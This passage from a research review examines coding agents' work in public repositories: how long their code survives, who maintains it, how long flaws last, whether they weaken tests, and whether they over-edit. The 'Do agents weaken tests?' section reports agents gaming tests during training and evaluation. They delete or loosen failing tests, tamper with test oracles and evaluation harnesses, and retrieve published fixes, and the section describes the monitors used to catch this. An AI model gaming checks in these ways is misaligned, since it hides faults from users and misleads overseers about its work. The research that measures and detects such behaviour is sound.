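| Devin, within repositories | 11 / 4 / 7 | 0 / 22 / 0 |

All 88 analyses reuse the same code, so the 13 significant results are not independent. To see what chance would produce, the researchers shuffled the agent and human labels among pull requests 500 times and repeated every analysis. The shuffled labels rarely produced as many "longer" results as the real labels did for human-supervised agents (*p* = 0.008 both across and within repositories).

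That result comes mainly from Copilot. Within the same repositories, its lines had a hazard ratio of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.95). Claude Code's hazard ratio was 0.93, but that estimate rests on 31 pull requests and its interval runs from 0.14 to 1.95, so we can infer almost nothing about how long Claude Code's work lasts.

Copilot's code may last because it is good, but there are other possible reasons. Copilot often revises its work in a public pull request before the merge, so some early changes aren't counted. The human-supervised agents also had more of their lines in new files and tests. After adjustment for this difference, the advantage is still significant when edits to names, values and formatting don't count as changes (hazard ratio 0.74). But the researchers couldn't adjust for the type of task, and developers may give Copilot work in parts of the project that seldom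 change.

The apparent evidence that Devin's code is short-lived mostly disappears after accounting for clustering. The number of results in which its code is changed sooner than human code falls from 15 of 22 to 3, and shuffling the labels often produces that many. But this is not evidence that Devin's code lasts as long as human code, because only 31 repositories contain both, and the within-repository comparison could reliably detect a difference only if Devin's code changed at less than a third or more than three times the human rate.

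#### Do the four studies still disagree?

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab applied approximations of the published methods to their own data. They found a hazard ratio of 0.92 within repositories when they combined all agents and counted each line once, as Xia and Miller did. Neither this ratio nor Xia and Miller's 1.11 differs significantly from 1, so the two datasets don't conflict on overall survival.

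In a version of Popescu and colleagues' comparison, 91.7% of human lines were unchanged after three weeks, compared with 81.8% for Claude Code, 88.6% for Devin, 93.2% for Codex and 96.1% for Copilot. When code was compared within the same repositories, only Copilot's differed significantly from human code, and it lasted longer. Differences between projects may therefore account for some of what Popescu and colleagues found.

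Xia and Miller's result on corrective changes is harder to settle. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab found fewer corrective changes in agent code than in human code when they identified bug fixes mainly by keywords in commit messages (hazard ratio 0.68), but more when they used language models (1.37). Neither difference was statistically significant. The second result is more credible, because the language models' labels matched human labels much better than the keyword rules' labels did (Cohen's kappa of about 0.7 against 0.38). It is also close to Xia and Miller's 1.49, so these results don't refute their finding.

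#### A checklist for later studies

The paper turns these results into ten recommendations:

1. Follow lines through renames and moves, and repeat the analysis with a second tracking method.
2. Remove third-party and generated files, and report results both by line and by pull request.
3. Separate changes in formatting from changes in structure.
4. Use language models rather than keywords to classify the purpose of a change, and check them against human labels.
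5. Compare code within repositories, and state how small a difference the study could detect.
6. Cluster standard errors by repository.
7. State how long the study follows the code, and which pull requests this leaves out.
8. State what counts as later work and how the study identifies who did it.
9. Check whether the hazard ratio changes over time.
10. Publish the results of all reasonable combinations of choices.

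The seventh item can matter a lot. When the researchers kept only pull requests with at least eight months of follow-up, Devin's hazard ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.70. It rose because the requirement removed 62% of Devin's lines, including the huge pull request to pdfme, not because the follow-up was longer.

Xia and Miller's study already follows several of these recommendations, including the comparison within repositories and the clustering. However, it treats all agents as one group and counts every line equally, so a few large contributions could strongly influence its results.

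### Who changes agent code after the merge?

Sawada and colleagues found that people made 83% of the later commits to files that agents had created. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the merged code also opened most of the verified fixes to it. Both findings can be true because most later changes don't repair a fault in the original work. If 10 of 100 later changes are such repairs, and the agent makes 7 of those 10 but only 5 of the other 90, it makes 70% of the fixes and 12% of all changes.

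The data in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* fit this explanation. People made 87.7% of the 2,070 commits that changed agent code. When an agent made the change, it was usually the agent that had written the code. Devin, for example, made 85 of the 88 agent commits that changed Devin's code.

Agents open a larger share of the follow-up pull requests when the follow-up period is shorter. Within 30 days of the merge, agents opened 25.5% of the follow-up pull requests that changed Devin's code and 13.3% of those that changed code by the human-supervised agents. Within seven days, the share for Devin's code was 29.9%, or 37.7% if a follow-up counts once for each earlier pull request whose code it changed. People still made most of the changes under every counting method in the study.

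Devin and Copilot also return to their code for different reasons. Devin changed its own code a median of 2.8 days after the merge, compared with 42 days for Copilot. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab read 20 of these commits from each agent. Fourteen of Devin's continued the original task or a series of similar ones, compared with six of Copilot's. Many of Devin's early changes are therefore probably planned follow-up work rather than a sign that the original code was bad.

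These figures probably overstate the human share, because both studies identify agents mainly by the account that made the commit, and Codex and Claude Code often commit from the developer's account. Using co-author lines as well to identify agents lowers the human share in the second study from 87.7% to 83.7%.

Xia and Miller report a much larger role for agents, which made nearly half of all changes to agent-written lines. Even counted by lines instead of commits, agents in the AIDev data made only 9.8% of the changes to code by the human-supervised agents and 5.7% of the changes to Devin's code, so the choice of unit doesn't explain the gap. A more likely explanation is that Xia and Miller selected projects with sustained agent activity and followed them until May 2026, five months longer. People may still do most of the maintenance in projects that use agents only occasionally.

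### How long do the flaws last?

Static-analysis tools look for known bad patterns in code without running it. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) used such tools to check 302,579 commits from 6,299 repositories, all marked as the work of Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin. The researchers scanned the changed files before and after each commit and counted new issues on the lines it had changed.

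The researchers found 484,366 new issues. About 89% were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. Another 6% were likely errors, and 5% were security problems. The researchers could follow 464,900 of the issues to the latest version of the repository, and 105,364 (22.7%) were still there.

Age made little difference to the share of issues still present, which was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. Perhaps developers remove most issues early or not at all, although the older and newer commits may differ in other ways.

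A flaw in agent-written code can last anywhere from a few hours to more than a year. In the Firecrawl project, Devin added a call that used an undefined variable, which would crash that part of the program. A maintainer fixed it after 42 days. In December 2024, Devin added a web request to a search tool for CrewAI without setting a time limit, so the program could wait forever if the server didn't respond. That line was still in the latest version Liu and colleagues checked.

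Not all of the other 77.3% of issues were fixed deliberately, because if somebody deletes or rewrites a whole file, all of its issues count as resolved. In a manual check of 99 issues, about 14% were false alarms, and the method was wrong on whether an issue was still present in about 15% of cases.

The same check suggests that the 22.7% may not describe a typical commit. The published error rates imply that about 48 of the 99 issues were still present, roughly twice the overall rate. The researchers drew these issues from a random sample of commits, so a few commits with very many short-lived issues may be lowering the overall figure.

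Liu and colleagues can't show whether agents' flaws last longer than people's because their study has no human comparison group. They left one out because unmarked AI work would have contaminated it. Xia and Miller compare agents and humans, but only on how many flaws each introduces. Per line of source code changed, agent commits introduced 1.14 times as many security warnings as human commits, and 1.51 times as many of the most severe kind.

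## Do agents weaken tests?

Failing tests reveal many flaws in code. If an agent can't make a failing test pass by fixing the code, it can edit the test instead, which leaves the flaw hidden. Researchers have observed agents doing this in laboratory studies. Evidence from public repositories is inconclusive about whether agents do it more often than people, mainly because the usual measures don't distinguish weakened tests from updated ones.

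A test runs some code and compares the result with the right answer. The part that makes the comparison, usually a line called an assertion, is the test's oracle. A change weakens a test if it lets faulty code pass that would have failed before. Several kinds of edit can do this, and each can also have an innocent reason.

| Change | How it can hide a fault | Innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting or skipping a test | Nothing checks the behaviour any more | The project removed the feature, or the test fails at random |
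| Loosening an assertion | The test accepts wrong results as well as right ones | The old assertion insisted on an irrelevant detail |
| Changing the expected value | The test now demands the wrong result | The task was to change the result |
| Replacing real code with a mock (a stand-in that imitates it) | The test no longer runs the faulty part | The real component is slow, costly or unavailable |
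| Altering the automated checks | The failing test no longer runs, or no longer blocks a merge | The project dropped support for an old system |

Developers often have innocent reasons for deleting or loosening tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 study of six Java programs, done long before coding agents existed. When a change made a test fail, developers deleted the test more often than they repaired it, usually because the code it tested no longer existed. Some tests should also be loosened because they are too strict. *The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) describes tests from real pull requests that pass only if the output reproduces the original developer's typing errors.

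### Why training could reward it

Companies train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a program runs tests on each result, and training makes the behaviour in the passing attempts more likely. The tests are an imperfect measure of what the user wants, so training can also reinforce ways of passing them without solving the problem.

Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, describe a typical version of this process, which they used to train a small coding model at Microsoft Research. The model makes eight attempts at each task. Leaving aside an adjustment for length, an attempt that passes the tests gets a reward of 1 and one that fails gets 0. Training then uses each attempt's advantage:

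advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

Suppose two attempts fix the bug, one weakens the failing test, and five fail. If the grader runs the edited test, three attempts get a reward of 1, and each has an advantage of about 1.29. Training then reinforces the weakened test as much as each real fix. If the grader restores the original test before running it, the weakening attempt gets a reward of 0 and an advantage of about −0.58, so training discourages it.

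Restoring the tests removes the reward for editing them, but an agent can still be rewarded for other shortcuts, such as looking up the published fix or writing code that handles only the cases in the tests it can see.

### Laboratory evidence

Milanese and colleagues trace the concern to Anthropic's 2025 system card for its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and to *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2026). Both report agents changing expected values or deleting tests instead of fixing the code. *ImpossibleBench* is a benchmark whose tests contradict the written task. An agent that does what the task says can't pass them, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

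More recent work measures such behaviour during ordinary training or evaluation. The Qwen Team used an automated reviewer to classify what an internal model did while attempting tasks made from GitHub pull requests. Overall, 60.0% of attempts passed.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
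| Writing a patch with the grader in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the evaluation harness | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the test oracle | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Attempts that tampered with the oracle passed less often than average. The Qwen Team takes this as a sign that its protections had made tampering less rewarding. It's also possible that the agent tampered mostly on tasks it couldn't otherwise solve, which would make the pass rate low even if tampering sometimes worked.

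This list also shows that a repository can reveal little of the problem. An edited test appears in the diff, but a search for the published fix appears only in the agent's trajectory, which projects rarely keep.

The Qwen Team then penalized suspicious attempts during training. Across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that triggered its monitor fell from 37.8% to 1.3%. The team's examples of what the monitor flags are mostly ways to find an existing fix, so these figures don't measure how often the model weakened tests.

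Kim and colleagues looked for cheating in two stages. First, a simple rule flagged the 21.3% of attempts that edited test files or inspected earlier commits. Three language models then judged the flagged attempts, and a majority vote confirmed attempted cheating in about 2.5% of all attempts, mostly by weakening a test used for grading. None of it worked, because the system overwrote the edited tests with the originals. The rate of attempted cheating stayed at or below 3.0% in every round of training, while the model's benchmark score rose from 49.1% to 61.5%.

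Only about 12% of flagged attempts (2.5 / 21.3) turned out to be cheating, so a repository study that treated every edited test as suspicious would mostly be counting ordinary work.

### How agents change tests in real projects

Milanese and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of agents' and people's tests. They collected 114,134 pull requests merged in 391 Java repositories between January 2025 and April 2026. Of these, 18,375 carried a mark of an agent, nearly always Codex, Copilot or Claude Code. Every repository had at least ten pull requests with such a mark and ten without. Most of the projects are small, with a median of three stars. The data are much more recent than AIDev's 2025 pull requests, since 40% of the agent pull requests date from the last two months of the period.

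The main model resembles the one that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used for merge rates, but it also adjusts for the size of the pull request and lets the gap between agents and humans vary by repository:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + (*β* + *b*) × agent + *γ* × log(size)

Here *p* is the probability of an outcome such as adding a test, *a* is the repository's baseline, and "agent" is 1 for agent pull requests and 0 for human ones. The average difference between agents and humans is *β*, and *b* is how far one repository departs from that average. The odds ratio for a typical repository is *e* to the power *β*.

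Across all repositories combined, agents and humans changed test code about equally often (60.1% and 59.4%). Within the same repository, agents changed it clearly more often than humans did. The pooled figures don't show this difference because agents do more of their work in repositories where pull requests change tests less often.

| Outcome in a typical repository | Human | Agent | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
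|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request changes test code | 45.8% | 55.0% | 1.65 (1.46 to 1.88) |
| Adds a test of code it changes | 34.5% | 43.3% | 1.56 (1.42 to 1.72) |
| Modifies a test of code it changes | 26.4% | 21.7% | 0.76 (0.69 to 0.85) |
| Deletes a test of code it changes | 4.6% | 3.7% | 0.77 (0.66 to 0.91) |

The last three rows cover pull requests that change both tests and other code. The same pattern holds for tests unrelated to the code change and for pull requests that change only tests. Across the three settings, the odds ratios range from 1.50 to 1.58 for adding tests, 0.70 to 0.76 for modifying them, and 0.51 to 0.77 for deleting them.

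Milanese, Vitale and colleagues had already reported this pattern in AIDev in *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (2026). They read 633 pull requests that changed tests. Agents modified existing tests alongside other code in 20.6% of their pull requests, compared with 43.5% for humans. Both groups rarely deleted tests alongside other code. Agents did so in 3 of 339 pull requests and humans in 14 of 294.

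These results are evidence against the idea that agents routinely delete tests that get in their way. However, deleting fewer tests isn't always better, because code changes can make a test out of date. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which three agents were good at repairing failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed and didn't check the new behaviour. Agents may therefore neglect old tests more often than they weaken them.

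Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) found in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* that the share of agent pull requests that added or modified a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Their count leaves out deleted test files, so it can't show whether deletions rose as well.

### What the measures record

Milanese and colleagues used three measures to assess whether a test still checks as much after an agent modifies it. An assertion counts as removed if its exact code no longer appears in the test, and as added if it wasn't there before. A test loses its oracle if it had at least one explicit check before the change and has none afterwards.

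Suppose a function `f(x)` should return 3, but a bug makes it return 4, so `assertEquals(3, f(x))` fails. An agent replaces that line with `assertNotNull(f(x))`, which checks only that the result isn't null. In Java, this assertion can never fail if `f` returns a plain integer. The test is now almost useless, but the measures don't distinguish this edit from a harmless one.

| Edit to a test with one assertion | Removes an assertion | Adds an assertion | Loses its oracle | Effect on the test |
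|---|---|---|---|---|
| `assertEquals(3, f(x))` becomes `assertNotNull(f(x))` | Yes | Yes | No | Much weaker |
| `assertNotNull(f(x))` becomes `assertEquals(3, f(x))` | Yes | Yes | No | Much stronger |
| `assertEquals(3, f(x))` becomes `assertEquals(4, f(x))` | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on which value is right |
| The assertion disappears but `f(x)` still runs | Yes | No | Yes | Much weaker |
| The assertion moves into a helper method | Yes | No | Yes | None |
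| The developer marks the test `@Disabled` | No | No | No | The test no longer runs |

Other common measures are no better at detecting the first edit. The number of assertions stays at one. Code coverage, the share of lines that the tests run, stays the same because the test still calls `f(x)`. Tools that look for poor test design might report an improvement, since they often flag bare numbers such as 3 in an assertion. The project's automated check goes from failing to passing.

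Milanese and colleagues found that agents removed at least one assertion from 14.0% of the tests they modified in a typical repository, compared with 13.9% for humans (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.20). Agents added an assertion more often than humans did (23.5% against 19.6%). But both measures count rewritten assertions, so agents could weaken more tests than humans do, and strengthen fewer, without changing either figure.

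### Tests that lose their oracle

Losing the oracle is the closest of the three measures to weakening. It happened in 458 of the 57,858 test methods that agents modified (0.79%) and in 1,658 of the 336,752 that humans modified (0.49%). Agents seem worse in these raw figures, but the odds ratio in the within-repository model is 0.008, which seems to mean that agents do this far less often than humans.

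Both raw figures can be misleading. Most pull requests have no such losses and a few have many, so the figures depend heavily on a small number of projects.

The odds ratio of 0.008, which corresponds to a *β* of about −4.83, describes only a typical repository, and repositories vary enormously around it. The *b* values, which are the departures from this average, have an estimated standard deviation of 6.29. In a repository one standard deviation above the average, *β* + *b* is −4.83 + 6.29 = 1.46, an odds ratio of about 4.3, which means that agents do worse than humans. If the departures follow a normal distribution, as the model assumes, 95% of repositories have odds ratios between about 0.00000004 and 1,800, a range so wide that it suggests no single number can summarize the data.

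The same assumption implies that agents lose oracles more often than humans in about 22% of repositories, which matches the estimate by Milanese and colleagues. The confidence interval for the odds ratio was entirely above 1 in seven repositories and entirely below 1 in none.

A typical repository also provides very little information. The model's estimate of the human rate of lost oracles there is 0.16%, and agents modified an average of 148 test methods per repository. If agents lost oracles at the human rate, they would lose about 0.24 per repository, so most repositories would have no agent losses.

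The confidence interval of 0.001 to 0.056 is probably also too narrow. For the other two measures, the model adjusts for similarities among tests in the same pull request. The researchers had to drop that adjustment here, so one pull request that removes many oracles counts as many separate pieces of evidence.

Milanese and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do. They also didn't inspect the lost oracles, some of which may be assertions that moved into helper methods. There are only 458 agent cases, so somebody could read them all. But the study covers only merged pull requests, so this would still miss weakened tests that reviewers noticed and rejected.

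### New tests that check too little

Besides weakening existing tests, agents can add new ones that are weak from the start. In Milanese and colleagues' data, 6.4% of the tests that agents added had no explicit oracle, compared with 10.6% of those that humans added. Such tests fail only if the code crashes. Humans put more of their checks in helper methods, which the measure doesn't count, so the real difference may be smaller.

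In *Testing with AI Agents*, Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) found that agent-written tests in nine TypeScript projects had a median of two assertions, compared with one in human-written tests. In the Java study, the average number of assertions was almost the same for both groups (2.39 and 2.36) after adjustment for project and test length.

The evidence on test coverage is mixed. When a pull request changed both tests and other code, Milanese and colleagues found no significant difference in how much of the new code the project's tests ran (51.3% for agents and 48.1% for humans). In pull requests that changed only tests, agents' tests ran 44.5% of the lines in the classes they touched, compared with 55.6% for humans' tests. This difference needs confirmation because only 11 repositories had test-only pull requests from both groups.

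Many agent tests may repeat what existing tests already do. According to Milanese and colleagues, Dipongkor and colleagues measured whether agents' tests ran any newly added lines that the existing tests did not. Among pull requests that changed both code and tests, the agents' tests did so in only 35.9% of those in Java and 22.5% of those in Python. The other tests could still be useful, because a test can check a line more strictly than the existing tests that already run it.

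### Mocks

A developer might test a payment function with a mock that imitates the bank and always replies "approved". The test is fast and doesn't move any money, but it can't detect a problem in the connection to the real bank, and it can keep passing after the bank changes its replies.

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined about 1.25 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. Among commits that added or changed tests, 36% of agent commits introduced a mock, compared with 26% of the others.

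Part of this gap comes from differences between projects. In the 282 repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the median share was 27% for agents and 24% for others, a difference that Hora and Robbes call negligible. In the 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits, it was 36% for agents and 28% for others, a difference they call small.

Hora and Robbes searched for new names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", and didn't check what the test had used before, so the remaining difference doesn't mean that agents replace real code with mocks in existing tests. They also didn't adjust for commit size, and larger commits have more chances to include a mock. Commits that add new tests also have more chances to include one, and agents add new tests more often than people do.

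Some projects tell agents to use mocks. Home Assistant, a home automation project, tells Copilot to mock external services, and 61 of the project's 87 agent commits to tests added a mock. The browser-use project tells agents to use real objects for everything except language models. Hora and Robbes found only five agent commits there that added mocks, two of which seemed to break the rule.

### Changes to the automated checks

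An agent can also leave the test alone and change the configuration that decides which checks run. On GitHub, for example, a setting called `continue-on-error` lets a job succeed even if one of its steps fails.

Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, measured how often agents edit the files that configure automated checks and deployment in AIDev's popular subset. Of 711,923 file changes, 23,161 (3.25%) were to YAML files, which projects use for many kinds of settings. Of those, 7,817 (about 1.1% of all file changes) involved automated checks or deployment. They appeared in 2,383 pull requests, about 7% of the total.

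Projects merged 67.8% of the agents' pull requests that changed configuration and 71.8% of the rest. The automated runs succeeded 75.6% of the time with such changes and 74.9% without. Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their other code.

Success rates can't rule out weakening, because removing a failing check makes a run more likely to succeed. GitHub usually runs the configuration from the pull request itself, so an agent's edit can affect that pull request's result. Ghaleb didn't classify whether the edits made the checks stricter or looser, or compare them with human edits. So the data show how often agents had an opportunity to weaken the checks, but not how often they did.

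A follow-up study could search the 7,817 changes for deleted test jobs, narrower lists of tests and new uses of `continue-on-error`. It would also need to check the reason for each change, since a project may deliberately ignore failures on an experimental system.

### A stronger test from public data

Researchers could get better evidence by running the tests instead of only comparing their text. They would start with pull requests in which an automated check fails, the next commit edits only test files, and the check then passes. That commit doesn't change the code under test, so the test edit must have made the check pass, unless the test fails at random. Running each version several times would rule out most random failures.

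The next step is to run the old and new tests on both the code from before the pull request and the final code. In the earlier example, `f(x)` returned 3 before the pull request and returns 4 after it.

| Test | On the old code | On the new code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: `assertEquals(3, f(x))` | Passes | Fails | The behaviour changed |
| Edited to `assertNotNull(f(x))` | Passes | Passes | The test accepts both behaviours |
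| Edited to `assertEquals(4, f(x))` | Fails | Passes | The test requires the new behaviour |

The first row confirms that the pull request broke something the original test required. The other two rows distinguish a loosened assertion from a changed expected value, which assertion counts can't do.

This still doesn't show whether the edit was wrong. If the user asked for the function to return 4, the third row is a correct update. If the request was unrelated, the agent probably broke the function and changed the test to match. Someone would have to compare each edit with the original request, ideally without knowing whether an agent or a person made the edit. The study would also need human edits from the same repositories, because people weaken tests too.

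Mutation testing could measure how much a change weakens a test. Researchers deliberately introduce small errors into the code and count how many each version of the test detects. If one error makes `f(x)` return 0, the original assertion fails but `assertNotNull` still passes.

Parts of this method are already in use. When the Qwen Team turns a pull request into a training task, it checks that the new tests fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. Dipongkor and colleagues ran the final code with and without each pull request's test changes, but they measured coverage, which stays the same when an assertion becomes looser.

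Before-and-after runs are difficult to do at scale because old versions of projects are often hard to build. Milanese and colleagues could automatically build only 150 of their 391 repositories. They completed the runs for 3,619 pull requests, about 5% of those that changed tests.

The failing step is also often missing from the public record, because an agent can edit a failing test before anyone publishes the work. Researchers could include these cases by running the old version of every modified test on the merged code, even if no public check failed. That would catch more weakened tests but also many more legitimate updates. The session logs in *AgentLogs* could help separate the two for GitHub's cloud agent platform, because they may show a test failing just before the agent edited it.

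## Do agents change more than they were asked to?

Developers also complain that agents do too much. A user asks for a one-line fix and gets the fix, a new helper class and a reformatted file. People call this "scope creep", but they use the term for three different things:

- A large change, which touches many lines or files.
- A tangled change, which serves several purposes, such as fixing a bug and adding a feature.
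- An unrequested change, which does something the user didn't ask for.

An agent goes beyond its task only when it makes a change the user didn't request. A large or mixed change may be what the user asked for, such as a 5,000-line migration or a bug fix together with a new feature. An unrequested change can also be tiny, such as one edited line that doubles a time limit.

A diff shows how large a change is, but judging whether the change was requested requires knowing the task. The user's prompt is usually missing from the public record, so the best substitute is the issue linked to the pull request. AIDev lists 4,923 linked issues for the 33,596 pull requests in its popular subset, so at most about 15% of those pull requests have a linked issue.

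An issue can also differ from the actual request. In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) compared 500 human pull requests from SWE-bench Verified with their issues. In 18 cases, later discussion had supplied missing details or changed what the developers wanted. The agent's own description can't supply the missing information, because some descriptions leave out significant changes (*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, 2026).

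### Are agents' changes larger than people's?

Studies disagree on whether agents make larger changes than people. In Watanabe and colleagues' matched sample, the median Claude Code pull request added 48 lines when first submitted, compared with 24 for the human ones. Both groups changed a median of two files. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* compared 31,268 closed agent pull requests and 6,135 human ones from AIDev, and found almost no difference in lines changed (a median of 90 for agents and 88 for humans). Agents changed slightly fewer files (3 against 4). *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) concludes that agents make smaller and more localized changes than people do.

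These studies measured different things in different samples. Watanabe and colleagues studied a single agent, counting the lines added in the first version of each pull request, and compared its work with work by the same developers. In the AIDev study, most of the agent work is by Codex, the human work comes from more popular repositories, and the count includes deleted lines. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* found a large difference in the number of commits but only small differences in lines. Codex users often revise in private, so a low number of commits isn't evidence that the agent limited its changes.

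The doubling that Watanabe and colleagues found is uncertain too. They tested several differences between the groups but report a significant result only for description length. The agents also worked on tests more often, and new tests add lines. Among the pull requests whose purpose the researchers classified, 18.8% of the agent ones changed tests, compared with 4.5% of the human ones. In Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' matched Python sample, agents changed fewer files than humans, but the difference was negligible.

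Reviewers sometimes reject an agent's work for its size. In Watanabe and colleagues' study, 3 of the 92 rejected pull requests were turned down as "too large". That tied for third among the known reasons, but most of the rejections had no explanation. One maintainer closed a pull request "in favor of smaller, more focused PRs". That complaint is about how hard the change was to review, and the developer may have asked for everything in it.

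### Do agents combine more tasks?

Watanabe and colleagues found more than one purpose in 85 of 213 merged Claude Code pull requests (39.9%), compared with 27 of 221 human ones (12.2%). The most common combinations added tests to a feature, a bug fix or a refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does. Many projects expect tests with every change, so these combinations hardly count as doing more than was asked.

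Tests can't explain the whole gap, though. Only 40 of the 213 agent pull requests changed tests, so at least 45 of the 85 multi-purpose ones combined other purposes. Those 45 make up 21.1% of the sample, still well above the human 12.2%. Documentation might explain much of the rest, because it appeared in 47 agent pull requests, and documenting a new feature is also ordinary practice. The paper doesn't list every combination, so it doesn't show how many of the 85 joined unrelated tasks.

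The labelling may also have widened the gap. Two researchers read each pull request and could give it several labels. The median description was 355 words for agents and 56 for humans, so the researchers had more stated purposes to label in the agent pull requests. A person who fixes a bug and tidies a nearby function may mention only the bug fix.

Even a real difference in the number of purposes would not show whether the developer or the agent chose them. A developer who tells Claude Code to "fix this, add tests and update the docs" will get a pull request with three purposes and no unrequested work.

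### Comparing a pull request with its issue

People combined unrelated changes in single commits long before coding agents existed. Altunhan, Kamalı and Tüzün (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Classify Pull Request—Issue Alignments*, cite Herzig and Zeller's study of five Java projects, in which up to 20% of bug-fixing commits did this. They also cite a figure of 47% from Herbold and colleagues, but describe it as a maximum in one place and a typical share in another, so it's a poor basis for comparison.

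Comparing a pull request with its issue is a better way to look for unrequested work. Altunhan and colleagues use a scheme by Işık and colleagues that sorts pull requests into four classes. The examples in the table are for an imaginary issue that asks for column names in exported spreadsheets. The last column gives the results for 194 pull requests to Transformers, a popular machine-learning library.

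| Class | Example | Share in Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Adds the column names and nothing else | 68.0% |
| Missing | Adds the names to only some of the exports | 16.5% |
| Tangling | Adds the names and also changes the date format | 13.4% |
| Missing and tangling | Adds the names to only some exports and changes the date format | 2.1% |

About 15% of these pull requests, which were presumably written mostly by people, contained something unrelated to the issue. Exact matches made up 75.5% of the merged pull requests and 29.0% of those closed without a merge.

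Wang and colleagues found a lower rate in SWE-bench Verified, where 22 of the 500 human pull requests (4.4%) went beyond the issue. The rate is probably low because people had already screened this benchmark for suitable tasks. In 18 of the 22, the extra work addressed a different issue, so somebody had asked for it. The other four added a feature or bug fix that apparently wasn't linked to any issue.

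No study seems to have applied the four classes to agent pull requests. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) proposes automating the comparison as part of code review, and language models are fairly good at it. Wang and colleagues' checker was up to 92% accurate at deciding whether a pull request matched its issue. Finding out what the user requested is harder. SWE-chat and AgentLogs both contain users' prompts, so researchers could start by comparing each change with what the user typed. They would also need human changes classified by the same rules as a baseline, because a tangling rate of 15% for agents would be no worse than the rate in Transformers.

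### Removing parts of a patch to see whether they matter

In a controlled experiment, researchers choose the task, so they can test how much of the agent's patch the task required. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) did this in November for 7,660 successful patches by 18 models, all running in Copilot CLI, GitHub's agent for the terminal. Of these patches, 6,728 were for SWE-bench Verified and 932 were for DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks in five languages.

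The method has four steps:

1. Replay the agent's edits in order and record which step wrote each line.
2. Split the final patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines.
3. Undo one block, leave the others in place and run the task's tests again.
4. Count the block as needed if the tests now fail, then restore it and move on to the next.

A patch's score is the fraction of its code blocks that are needed. If a patch has five blocks and the tests still pass without one of them, it scores 0.8. The researchers scored the developers' original patches the same way.

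| | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, agents | 0.887 | 0.797 |
| Average score, developers | 0.864 | 0.785 |
| Tests as a share of agents' extra edits | 61% | 26% |
| Code as a share of agents' extra edits | 21% | 58% |

"Extra edits" here means unneeded blocks plus all changes to tests. The method can't score test changes because the benchmark replaces the test files before grading.

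On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but only 1.09 times as many when test files are excluded. Comparing total size would therefore mostly penalize agents for writing tests. Those tests were useful, and caught 68.1% of the small bugs that the researchers planted in the patched code, compared with 45.6% for the tests already in the same files.

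#### Do agents leave more unneeded code than developers?

Agents have slightly better average scores in the table, but the result for SWE-bench Verified reverses under a different check. The tasks' own tests miss a lot of useful behaviour, and by their standard 33% of the developers' code blocks are unneeded. (The developers' average score is better than this implies because it gives every patch equal weight, and large patches contain more of the unneeded blocks.)

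Goel and colleagues therefore added a second check. A language model writes extra inputs for the changed code, and a block also counts as needed if its effect on those inputs matches the developer's patch. With this check, only 3% of the developers' blocks count as unneeded, and the agents go from 2.3 percentage points ahead of the developers to 4.5 points behind. But the check favors developers because it uses their own patch as the standard, so the study doesn't settle which group over-edits more.

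Its findings about the unneeded code itself are firmer. On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch on SWE-bench Verified were not needed to pass the tasks' tests, and 89% of the unneeded blocks that the researchers probed changed what the program does. For example, a block might make the program report an error for an input similar to the one in the bug report. Only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded blocks came from steps in which the agent was exploring or debugging, while 83% came from steps that wrote the fix. The replayed sessions suggest that pointless code in a merged pull request is rarely left over from debugging, though an outsider might assume it is.

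The amount of unneeded code also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved about the same share of SWE-bench Verified tasks (80.6% and 81.4%), but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23. Both models used the same harness, and the gap remained when the researchers controlled for which tasks each model had solved, so the models themselves probably account for most of it. Public repositories rarely allow this comparison because they often omit the model's name.

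#### What the removal method misses

A block can count as unneeded by this measure even though the user requested it. If an issue asks for a new option and a clear error message, but the tests check only the option, the code for the message counts as unneeded. The method also undoes one block at a time. If two blocks guard against the same error, the tests still pass with either one removed, so both count as unneeded even though the program needs one of them.

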